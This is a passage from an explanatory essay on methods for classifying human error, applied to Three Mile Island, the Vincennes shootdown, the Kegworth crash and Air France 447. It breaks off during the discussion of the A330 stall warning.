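The percentages are shares of the accounts pilots gave, which may differ a good deal from shares of the errors they made. People remember frightening errors best, and an error that killed the pilot could be included only if someone else had seen it. No one counted the correct readings either. Pilots described misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet nine times as often as the matching error on a windowed tachometer (36 accounts to 4), but if they also looked at the altimeter nine times as often, the two instruments would be equally error-prone per look.

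Both studies started from the assumption that design causes many pilot errors, so the accounts they collected were not a neutral test of it. The accounts are strong evidence that particular designs make particular errors more likely, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents redesign would prevent.

Fitts and Jones asked about instruments and control devices in separate questions, but they found it hard to separate forgetting to check an instrument from forgetting to use a control device. They filed cases such as failing to unlock a gyroscope under control devices, which is probably why forgetting accounts for 18 percent of the errors in the control study and only 4 percent in the instrument study. Bad decisions, such as flying on into a storm, feature little in the results, but neither question asked about them, so the results don't show how common they were. The studies also give no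 figures on whether other analysts would have sorted the accounts in the same way, a problem that later work on coding accident records took up.

Four decades later, Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, adapted the questions to compare errors in flying, driving and using computers, and sorted the answers into the original categories. The control-device categories carried over better than the instrument ones, and drivers and computer users made very similar errors. This makes sense, because people can press the wrong key or turn a knob the wrong way on almost any machine, whereas a category like "multi-revolution dials" describes a piece of 1940s equipment. Flach and colleagues concluded that there may be a general basis for classifying human error across many levels of automation. Their results support this conclusion more strongly for errors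 in operating controls than for errors in taking in information.

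## Three Mile Island, 1979: an indicator light that misled its operators

On 28 March 1979, an indicator light misled the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The light showed that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was still open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. Fitts and Jones wanted cockpit instruments to have flags that would warn pilots of a failure, but such a flag would not have helped these operators because the light was working as designed.

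The operators made two serious errors that morning, and the evidence points to a different diagnosis for each. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, attributed the accident more broadly to "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures".

### What the operators saw

In this kind of reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank connected to the cooling circuit, the pressuriser, holds water with steam above it. No instrument at Three Mile Island showed how much water covered the fuel, so the operators estimated it from the water level in the pressuriser.

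At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. So far the plant was behaving as it should, although the fuel continued to give off heat, as it does long after a shutdown. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

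As the pressure kept falling, an emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators then saw the water level in the pressuriser rise. Water elsewhere in the circuit was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser towards the open valve. The gauge showed the level correctly, but the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators were used to keeping this level within set limits, and they feared the plant was "going solid", meaning that water would fill the pressuriser and leave no steam to cushion pressure changes. They cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

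More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. About eight minutes in, an operator discovered that the valves in the backup feedwater lines were closed, which gave the crew a second problem.

The relief valve had a block valve on the same line, which operators could close to stop a leak if the relief valve stuck open. Nobody closed it until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Even then, the staff did not realise how little water was left. The fuel overheated, and later examinations showed that about half of it had melted. Almost all the radioactive iodine it released stayed inside the plant.

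### The valve and the emergency cooling

The operators' first error was to leave the block valve open, and their second was to cut the emergency cooling. The second error did more harm. According to the President's Commission, if the operators had left the cooling at full flow, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open.

The light supports diagnosing the first error as an input-channel fault. The operators saw the light and read it correctly, but it did not show the valve's position, which they needed to know. Unlike the stuck pump gauge, the light could not have been fixed by replacing it with another of the same kind, because the fault was in what its designers had chosen to measure.

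There is also evidence of a decision error. The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light and "did not heed other indications". The pipe leading from the valve was hot, and the tank that collected the discharge had filled and overflowed. The reactor pressure also stayed low, which is hard to explain if nothing is leaking. But some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the valve had leaked slightly for some time before the accident. An operator who knew about the leak could reasonably have discounted the hot pipe, though it is harder to defend discounting the low pressure for two hours.

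The second error, unlike the first, was a failure of decision. The pressuriser gauge was accurate and the operators read it correctly, but they concluded from the high level that the reactor had plenty of water. No instrument showed the water over the fuel, so an analyst could also call this an input-channel fault. That would stretch the term a long way, because an analyst can nearly always imagine an instrument that would have shown the right answer. It seems fairer to ask whether a well-trained operator could have reached the right answer with the instruments available. One probably could have, since a high level together with low pressure should have raised the suspicion that water was boiling.

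The operators had not had that training, and they were not the first to make this error. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. The consequences were less serious because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, also saw the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island. No one passed the warning on to the companies running the plants.

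As with the pilots' altimeter errors, the repetition suggests that shared training and equipment contributed more than individual carelessness. At Three Mile Island, supervisors and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening after they took over, which suggests that the original crew was not unusually poor.

Of Fass's remaining functions, action seems to have been sound, since the operators reduced the flow as they intended. Control is harder to judge. The operators did not check their belief about the valve against the other readings, which looks like a failure of control, but they also had to attend to the alarms. The record does not show how much better a crew would have checked with fewer alarms.

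The accident also shows a difficulty with Fass's method, in which the analyst compares what the operator did with what the prescribed rule required. The rules at Three Mile Island were poor. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not mention that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed the block valve. An operator who followed it perfectly could still have left the leak running, and the analyst would have found no error.

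### Official findings and the changes that followed

The President's Commission did not choose between the equipment and the operators. It found that equipment failures had started the accident and helped to hide the plant's true condition, that deficient training had left the staff unprepared, and that they had made some improper decisions. The regulator then required changes at US plants that dealt with each of these problems:

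| Problem | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Valve position | The light showed only the signal to close | An indicator that responds to the valve itself or to flow in its discharge pipe |
| Boiling in the reactor | Operators relied on the pressuriser level | A display of how close the water is to boiling |
| Control room | Too many alarms, and key indicators on the back of the panel | A review of each control room, and one display for the most important safety readings |
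| Training | Deficient | More practice on simulators, and an adviser with engineering training on each shift |
| Procedures | Inadequate for leaks and for operating the pressuriser | New procedures based on symptoms |

The last change is especially relevant to diagnosis by function. Under the old procedures, operators had to work out which accident they were facing and then find the instructions for it. With the new ones, they can respond to a symptom, such as water close to boiling, before they know its cause, so a wrong diagnosis does less damage.

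### Rasmussen's three layers

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, spent much of his career on how operators of such plants think and fail. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, set out a method for analysing reports of operators' errors. It has three layers, which cover what failed, how it failed and why. For the first layer, the analyst works through a chart of questions, which in slightly simplified form are:

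1. Did the operator realise that something needed doing? If not, detection failed.
2. Did the response fit the actual state of the system? If not, identification failed.
3. Was the operator's overall goal, such as safety or economy, acceptable to the plant?
4. Did the state the operator was aiming for suit that goal and the system's present state?
5. Would the chosen task bring the system to that state?
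6. Was the sequence of acts right for the task?
7. Did the operator carry out each act correctly? If not, execution failed.

The analyst stops at the first "no". For the valve, the answer to the first question is yes, because the operators knew that the plant needed attention. The answer to the second is no, because they responded as if the relief valve were closed, so identification failed. Cutting the emergency cooling also counts as a failure of identification. The operators' goal of protecting the plant was acceptable, and they carried out the reduction correctly, so a broader list of functions that recorded only a failed "decision" would lose some useful detail.

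Even this result depends on how the analyst frames the first question. If the question is only about the relief valve, the operators did not realise that anything needed doing, and the label changes to detection. Hollnagel and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are ambiguous and that analysts need conventions for using them. In one of their examples, a technician finds the right fault but plans the repair badly because he misjudged the internal state of the equipment. They classify this as a failure of procedure, although at a more detailed level it is a failure of identification.

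The first layer doesn't cover the misleading light because Hollnagel and colleagues left observation out of it. Poor observation can play a part in any of the later steps, so they put it in the second layer, which covers psychological mechanisms. Two of these mechanisms closely fit Three Mile Island. "Information assumed, not observed" describes the operators' belief that the valve had closed. "Familiar association short cut" describes responding to a familiar cue that is only part of the available information, as the operators did with the pressuriser level.

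The third layer covers causes outside the operator. The analyst first asks whether a technical fault interfered with the task, other people distracted the operator, or the situation demanded too much of him. The stuck valve and the flood of alarms belong in this layer. The analyst records noise and heat separately, as conditions that make an error more likely, because they don't start a chain of events and so don't count as causes.

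The layers improve on a single list of functions because an analyst who has written "identification" still has two questions to answer. They don't ensure a good answer, though. Hollnagel and colleagues offered their causes only as illustrations and expected each industry to draw up its own list. If a list had no entry for indicators that show a command instead of a result, an analyst could easily overlook the light.

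When working from routine reports of long accidents, they normally classified only the first failure, because after one wrong decision the situation becomes too complex for the analyst to judge the basis of the next. For complex events, they recommended detailed interviews or work on simulators. The interviewers would record what the operator knew or believed, intended and expected to happen at each decision.

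### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen also distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule that has worked before or that someone has taught them. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to set an explicit goal and reason from an understanding of how the system works.

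An operator can use the same instrument in three ways. If he keeps adjusting a valve to hold a level steady, he is using the gauge as a continuous signal for a skilled movement. If he thinks "the level is high, so reduce the flow", he is using it as a sign that triggers a rule. If he asks how the level can rise while the pressure falls, he is using it to reason about the physics. At Three Mile Island, only reasoning about the physics would have revealed the boiling, and the operators seem to have mostly followed rules.

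Their testimony to Congress supports this reading. Edward Frederick said he had interpreted the gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the plant's designers had anticipated. He added that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications". His colleague Craig Faust described the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied, when no one had written a procedure for what was happening. Rasmussen thought people find it hard to stop looking for a rule that fits and start reasoning from scratch.

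The levels help analysts choose a remedy. More practice with the usual rules would have made the operators cut the flow sooner. They needed a better rule, or a warning that the usual one did not apply. The level also depends on the person, because a task that a beginner has to plan may be routine for someone with experience, so an analyst can't determine the level from a description of the task alone.

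### When operators skip steps

Rasmussen arranged the steps of a full decision as a ladder. On the way up, the operator notices that something needs attention, gathers information, identifies the state of the system and considers what it means for the plant's goals. On the way down, he chooses a task, plans a procedure and carries it out. Practised operators rarely go through every step. They go straight from a cue to an action, as a driver brakes at a red light without first thinking about what traffic signals are for.

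These leaps are usually correct, and an operator who reasoned everything out would often be too slow. But they are a problem for any method that looks for a failed step, because a missing step is not evidence of failure if good operators normally skip it. When Fass's analyst asks "why no D?", the answer may be that a skilled operator would not have made a separate decision at that point either.

Hollnagel and colleagues allow for this by having the analyst look for a step that the operator either performed wrongly or "inappropriately bypassed". Deciding what counts as inappropriate takes considerable judgement. Going straight from seeing the level rise to cutting the flow is sensible during ordinary operation but disastrous during a leak, although the operator's thinking may be the same. After the accident, everyone knows that the operators should have stopped to think. To judge them fairly,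 an analyst has to ask what could have alerted them to that beforehand.

Skipping a step and performing it badly may also need different remedies. Lessons in physics might have helped if the operators had tried and failed to work out the state of the reactor, but might have gone unused if a rising water level led them straight to a practised response without trying. A display of how close the water is to boiling helps in both cases, since it gives operators a safer cue to act on. Interviews can only partly distinguish the two cases, because people can usually report the rules they followed but can say very little about how they exercise an automatic skill.

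### Where the search for causes stops

By 1990, Rasmussen had come to doubt that accidents have a natural starting point for an analyst to discover. Every cause has earlier causes, so the search has to stop somewhere, and he argued that it tends to stop for practical reasons. The information runs out, or the analyst reaches a familiar kind of event that seems to explain enough, or finds something with a known remedy. Where the search stops also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to assign responsibility will stop at a person who could have acted differently, while someone who wants to improve the plant will stop at something an engineer can change. Operator error is a convenient stopping point for assigning responsibility, and often for improving the plant too, because retraining is always available.

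A search for the cause of the Three Mile Island accident could begin with the operators who cut the cooling and continue to the training that had taught them to fear a full pressuriser. It could then go back to the unheeded warnings from Davis-Besse and to a regulator that had concentrated on large leaks. A major government-funded safety study had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the more than 400 reactor-years that US plants had already run. An explanation that stops at any of these points is accurate as far as it goes, but the remedies differ considerably depending on where it stops.

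Diagnosis by function is particularly prone to this problem because its functions all describe the operator, so an analyst can easily stop there. Rasmussen's layer of outside causes makes this less likely, but the analyst still has to stop somewhere. Analysts can partly address the problem by asking, for each candidate cause, whether changing it would have prevented the damage. At Three Mile Island, leaving the cooling on would have prevented it, and an indicator of the valve's true position very probably would have too. A letter to the power companies after Davis-Besse quite possibly would have as well, and nobody would have needed to determine which of the operators' functions had failed in order to send one.

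## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong identification

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Vincennes had accurate measurements of the right things, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked a measurement they needed. The ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

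Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the crew's testimony and second-by-second tapes from the radar and computers. But Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Investigators had only the crew's memories of what they had told one another.

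### Seven minutes

The Iran-Iraq War had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, where US warships were escorting tankers. An Iraqi aircraft had hit a US warship, the Stark, by mistake the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Crews had standing instructions to label any aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

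The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a route that led almost straight towards the ship. About two minutes later, the crew began warning the aircraft by radio and got no answer. About a minute after the first warning, a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting.

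Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but held back when the aircraft reached that range, apparently because it was emitting none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Crew members then reported that it was descending and gaining speed. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

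| | Ship's recordings | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian code 6760 only | Military code 1100, and civilian codes such as 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, rising | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, rising | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, and falling by several accounts |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

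The crew read the altitude correctly until shortly before the end of the encounter. In a radio warning when the aircraft was 20 miles away, an operator gave its altitude as 10,000 feet, which matches the tapes. Some of the later figures may be errors of memory. One supervisor recalled 7,800 feet at six miles, but Fogarty found that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

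The aircraft's silence is also weak evidence of hostility, because the airliner's pilots had an input-channel problem of their own. Seven of the ten warnings went out on a military frequency. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later acknowledged that only one warning could not have been mistaken for a warning to another aircraft. It came from a nearby frigate, the Sides, 40 seconds before the launch.

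### From the radar to the captain

Some people initially suspected the sensors. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* described a fault that had degraded the ship's main radar for at least 16 days. But the tapes showed that the radar had tracked the airliner accurately throughout, so the fault could not explain the error. An investigator who checked the input channel only at the sensor would have found nothing wrong and might have turned next to the crew's state of mind, without checking the several displays, the numbering system and the people that the information passed through before it reached Rogers.

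The military code probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. To read an aircraft's code, the identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his screen, and his equipment then received replies from the area around that spot. That area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the reception area stayed near the airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far in that day's weather, so replies from a parked aircraft could have reached the ship. The supervisor read the code correctly but attached it to the wrong aircraft. The ship's main computer, which matched replies to aircraft automatically, never matched the military code to the airliner.

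Altitude was hard to follow because the four large screens in front of the senior officers could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. That appeared only on each operator's console, as one number among others. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one. Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates to the officers, might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. His listeners might also have mistaken ranges for altitudes.

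The large screens also made the airliner's course look odd. Its air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser showed the corridor as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, although it was well inside the corridor.

The ship's computers had also changed the airliner's track number, the label that operators used to call up its details. The Vincennes first listed it as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. Another ship's data soon attached 4474 to a US Navy aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the Navy aircraft that now had that number.

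Whatever the source of the false altitude, nobody corrected it before it reached Rogers. The coordinator used every gap on a crowded voice circuit to give updates, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. One officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

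A diagnosis by function gives a different result for each of these people:

| Operator | What reached him | What he did | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | A military code from the airfield | Reported an F-14 | Input-channel fault, which he could have caught by moving the listening area |
| Tactical information coordinator | A rising altitude on his console | Reported a descent | Perception error, or a slip in speaking |
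| Air-warfare adviser | Reports of a descent, with the true altitude on his console | Passed the reports on | Failure of control, since he did not check |
| Captain | Reports of a descending F-14 that ignored warnings | Fired | Input-channel fault |

Rogers's decision looks much more reasonable given what he heard than given what the radar recorded. His colleagues' spoken reports were part of his input channel, so a colleague's perception error became a fault in that channel. Rogers still bears some responsibility for the channel because he had helped to arrange it. He had transferred the job of coordinating air defence from the officer who normally did it to the adviser, who also had to report by radio to the regional command. Fogarty concluded that the radio work made it harder for the adviser to judge the aircraft for himself.

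Action, the remaining function, had little to do with the outcome. The clearest action errors delayed the launch. Another officer repeatedly pressed buttons to engage the target while the system was waiting for him to select a weapon.

### Who blamed what

Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. On the advice of Navy medical officers, he suggested that the coordinator was so sure the aircraft was an F-14 that he unknowingly made the evidence fit, an effect the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

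Rogers rejected this. According to Roberts, he quoted the medical team's own view that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people at separate displays to make the same misreading. That argument would be strong if they had judged independently, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have, and many of them were listening to the same voice circuits.

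Rogers preferred the track-number explanation. Dotterway (1992) supported it in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* after statistically comparing the tapes with the crew's recollections. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. One detail in the tapes favours this view. Less than three minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track 4474, flying at 448 knots, which was very close to the speed the crew reported and well above the airliner's.

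The timing fits less well. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after that check, and on Fogarty's timeline the altitude reports went wrong at that moment or later. The confusion could explain the speed and perhaps some earlier reports of a descent, but it less easily explains the last ones. Both explanations may be partly right.

The senior officers who reviewed the report also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, thought the adviser's final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the altitude alone probably would not have settled the question. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Crist had censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense had the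 censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the U.S. Department of Defense papers.

The journalists John Barry and Roger Charles, writing in Newsweek in 1992, blamed an overeager captain and a panicked crew, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, confirms that the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, against standing orders. If Rogers had not joined that fight, the crew would have had more time and less reason to expect an attack. On this view, the most important decision was to join the fight, which Rogers did before the airliner took off.

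David Carlson, captain of the Sides, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He had his missile radar lock on to it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. His own radar showed it climbing, and he judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information than he did. However, the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards her, so we can't tell how calmly Carlson would have judged it in Rogers's place.

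### Does perception come before decision?

The Vincennes crew had largely settled on an F-14 more than three minutes before the launch, and most of the false reports of a descent came later. If Fogarty is right, that conclusion shaped what the crew perceived. By Rogers's account, he got the wrong altitude because he asked about the wrong number, so a choice still came before the information. Lists such as PDAC suggest a different order, in which the operator perceives something, decides what it means and then acts. Fass describes his functions as a loop, but his lever example runs in one direction, from the beep to the movement.

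The psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle in *Cognition and Reality* (1976). A person's expectations about what is there and what will happen next, which Neisser calls a schema, direct where the person looks. What the person finds then changes the schema, which directs the next look. On the Vincennes, the crew expected an attack, so they paid attention to signs of one, such as the closing range and the unanswered warnings, and each sign strengthened the expectation.

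Neisser thought that the world also constrains what people perceive, and that good perceivers revise their schemas when the evidence doesn't fit. Carlson did this when he dropped the F-14 label. The hard question is therefore why the Vincennes crew did not do the same when several consoles showed the correct altitude. Part of the answer is probably that no display showed the altitude trend.

The philosopher John Dewey had raised a more basic objection in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896). Psychologists of his day explained a child's burnt finger as a chain in which the child sees a candle, reaches for it, feels the burn and pulls back. Dewey replied that seeing the candle is already an act, because the child turns and focuses its eyes, and that looking guides the hand throughout the reach. After the burn, the child sees the flame as painful. He also noted that a loud noise is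 a different stimulus for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone in the dark. Similarly, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was a different stimulus for a crew under fire than for one on a quiet patrol.

The boundary between perceiving and deciding is also unclear in the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s. They seldom compared options. Usually they recognised a fire as a familiar type and so knew which cues to watch, what to expect next and what to do. If there was time, they imagined how the action would work out before taking it. Klein and his colleagues later found much the same among naval officers. Moving from recognition to action in this way resembles the short cuts in Rasmussen's decision ladder. A crew that has identified an aircraft as an attacking fighter ignoring warnings has little left to decide.

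Klein's account also suggests how experts catch their errors. When they recognize a situation, they expect certain things to happen, and if those things do not happen, they have a warning that they may have misread the situation. Rogers seems to have responded to such a warning when he held his fire at 20 miles. The aircraft's climb should also have warned anyone who noticed it.

### Kegworth, 1989

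Plant and Stanton applied Neisser's cycle to an air accident in *Why did the pilots shut down the wrong engine?* (2012). In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The pilots felt a strong vibration, smelled smoke and shut down the undamaged right engine. The damaged engine failed as they came in to land, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth in England. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

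The pilots did not use a cockpit gauge that had correctly shown severe vibration in the left engine. An analyst could record this as a perception error, but Plant and Stanton asked why it happened. Vibration gauges on older aircraft had a reputation for being unreliable, and pilots had learned to give them little attention. The captain also believed, from his knowledge of the air-conditioning system, that smoke in the cabin indicated a fault in the right engine. When the pilots throttled that engine back, the smoke and vibration happened to ease, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. The captain later began to review what they had seen, but radio traffic interrupted him.

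This explanation changes the remedy. A larger gauge would have helped pilots who looked at it, but these pilots also needed to learn that the new model's gauges were trustworthy, and they had had no simulator practice with its instruments. The weakness of the analysis is that Plant and Stanton already knew the outcome. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find some past experience that would explain where the operator looked. The case for a schema is stronger when evidence of it predates the error, as the intelligence warnings to the Vincennes do.

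### Why analysts might keep the functions anyway

The functions may still be useful to an analyst even if they overlap and feed back into one another. Dewey kept the distinction between stimulus and response, but regarded them as different jobs within one continuous activity rather than as separate events. An analyst can treat perception and decision the same way and ask what information was available at a given moment and what the operator took it to mean.

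For the Vincennes, those questions lead to specific repairs. The listening area should follow the selected aircraft, the screens should show whether an aircraft is climbing, and someone should check a critical report before the captain acts on it. The crew probably did expect an attack, but that explanation is much harder to turn into a repair.

The cycle is a stronger reason to doubt that the first function to fail explains the later failures. Expecting an attack made the stray code believable, and the code strengthened that expectation, which may then have distorted how the crew read the altitude. An analyst could start this sequence at several points. Applying the functions again at each important moment, and noting what the operator already believed, would be safer than searching for a single first failure.

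### What the Navy tried afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for example by flying some target drones like airliners. Crowe asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Fogarty also recommended research on stress. Congress authorised a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress after five psychologists told it that stress had contributed to the shootdown. Roberts argues that the psychologists, who had worked from Fogarty's report and its endorsements, turned his speculation about stress into a finding, which then helped to justify the funding.

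The programme's results are useful even if she is right. Jeffrey Morrison and his colleagues built a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat. It would have made the airliner's climb visible, whether the crew had misread a number or called up the wrong track. In a simulator test with eight experienced naval teams, those using the prototype asked fewer questions to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The last result is less relevant to the Vincennes, because its crew fired on an aircraft that was not a threat.

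Other researchers worked on training. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and to adjust how they worked together as pressure rose. In simulations, these teams performed better than teams without the training. Marvin Cohen and his colleagues taught officers to treat their assessment of an aircraft as a story, look for facts that contradicted it and consider other explanations for those facts. In tests, these officers noticed more of the conflicting evidence and came up with more alternative explanations.

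## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: faulty sensors and automation

When a sensor on an automated aircraft is doubtful, the automation can either switch off and hand the flying to the pilots or keep acting on the sensor's readings. It switched off on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It kept acting on the readings on two Boeing 737 MAX 8s, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, which crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in total. The crew of the Vincennes made their mistake with accurate radar, but these three accidents each began with a wrong sensor reading, so the error should be easy to trace to the input channel.

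### Air France 447, minute by minute

Aircraft measure airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. On the night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes at nearly the same time. The captain had just gone to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and his more experienced colleague in the left seat was monitoring.

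*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and it loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

| Time | What reached the pilots | What they did | Function in question |
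|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; speeds collapse; the right-hand altitude reading drops by about 330 feet | The flying pilot takes over, fights a roll and pulls the nose up sharply | Action, or a response to a false altitude |
| 2:10:16 | Doubtful speeds, and failure messages that do not name the speed fault | Both say they have lost the speeds; neither calls for the procedure | Decision |
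| After 2:10:25 | Instruments that show a steep climb | The monitoring pilot asks for a descent; the flying pilot lowers the nose too little | Action and control |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning, then shaking | The flying pilot sets full thrust and pulls up | Perception or decision |
| About 2:11:06 | Three correct speeds that agree, at 185 knots | He keeps pulling up | Decision |
| About 2:11:45 | The speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain, just back, cannot work out what is happening | Input-channel fault |
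| After about 2:12:17 | The warning returns when the nose goes down | The flying pilot pulls up again at least twice | Decision, with a misleading input |

The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The pilot's first nose-up input looks like an error of action, since the aircraft didn't need it. In a simulation without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled but its altitude hardly changed. However, the blocked probes had made his altitude display wrong as well as his speed display, and BEA thinks he may have been trying to regain the 300 feet or so that he appeared to have lost. He was also startled, and the aircraft had just become more sensitive in roll.

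The decision at 2:10:16 is easier to classify. Both pilots had noticed that the speeds were gone, and the procedure for this was to hold a known nose-up angle and thrust until the speeds returned. Both had practised it in a simulator in the previous few months, but at low altitude and without the many failure messages that the real fault produced. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, yet the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The messages were accurate but left out the disagreement itself, which the pilots needed to know about, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed a command and not the valve's state.

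Control suffered in both pilots. The pilot flying was absorbed in keeping the wings level, while the pilot monitoring divided his attention among the messages, the climb and calling the captain. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The pilot monitoring also changed the source that fed his colleague's speed display, probably to give him a correct reading. The original source was about to recover, so the change prolonged the false reading.

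### The stall warning

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have taken it in, which would be a failure of perception or attention, or they may have heard it and dismissed it, which would be a failure of decision. BEA could not rule out either explanation. The flying pilot applied full thrust, as pilots were taught to do near a stall at low altitude, which suggests that he had heard the warning. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings told investigators that they had noticed the warning but tended to find it inconsistent with the other information they had.

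The pilot may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He later said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Several things could have given him that impression. His training had linked shaking to excessive speed as well as to a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The arrow on the speed display that predicts speed ten seconds ahead briefly showed acceleration, because the speed reading had jumped as the probe cleared. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars that pilots follow, had reappeared and was indicating a climb. A pilot who thinks he is too fast has good reason to raise the nose, so here too, what looks like very bad flying may have been a reasonable response to a false picture of the situation.

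The stall warning then became misleading. The A330's computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the stall warning cannot sound. On Air France 447, the angle passed 40 degrees, the measured speeds fell below the limit and the warning stopped, although the stall had become far worse. The warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, because the readings became valid, and stopped again when he raised it. To someone who doubted everything else in the cockpit, the warning would have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake, although it was the only way to recover from the stall.

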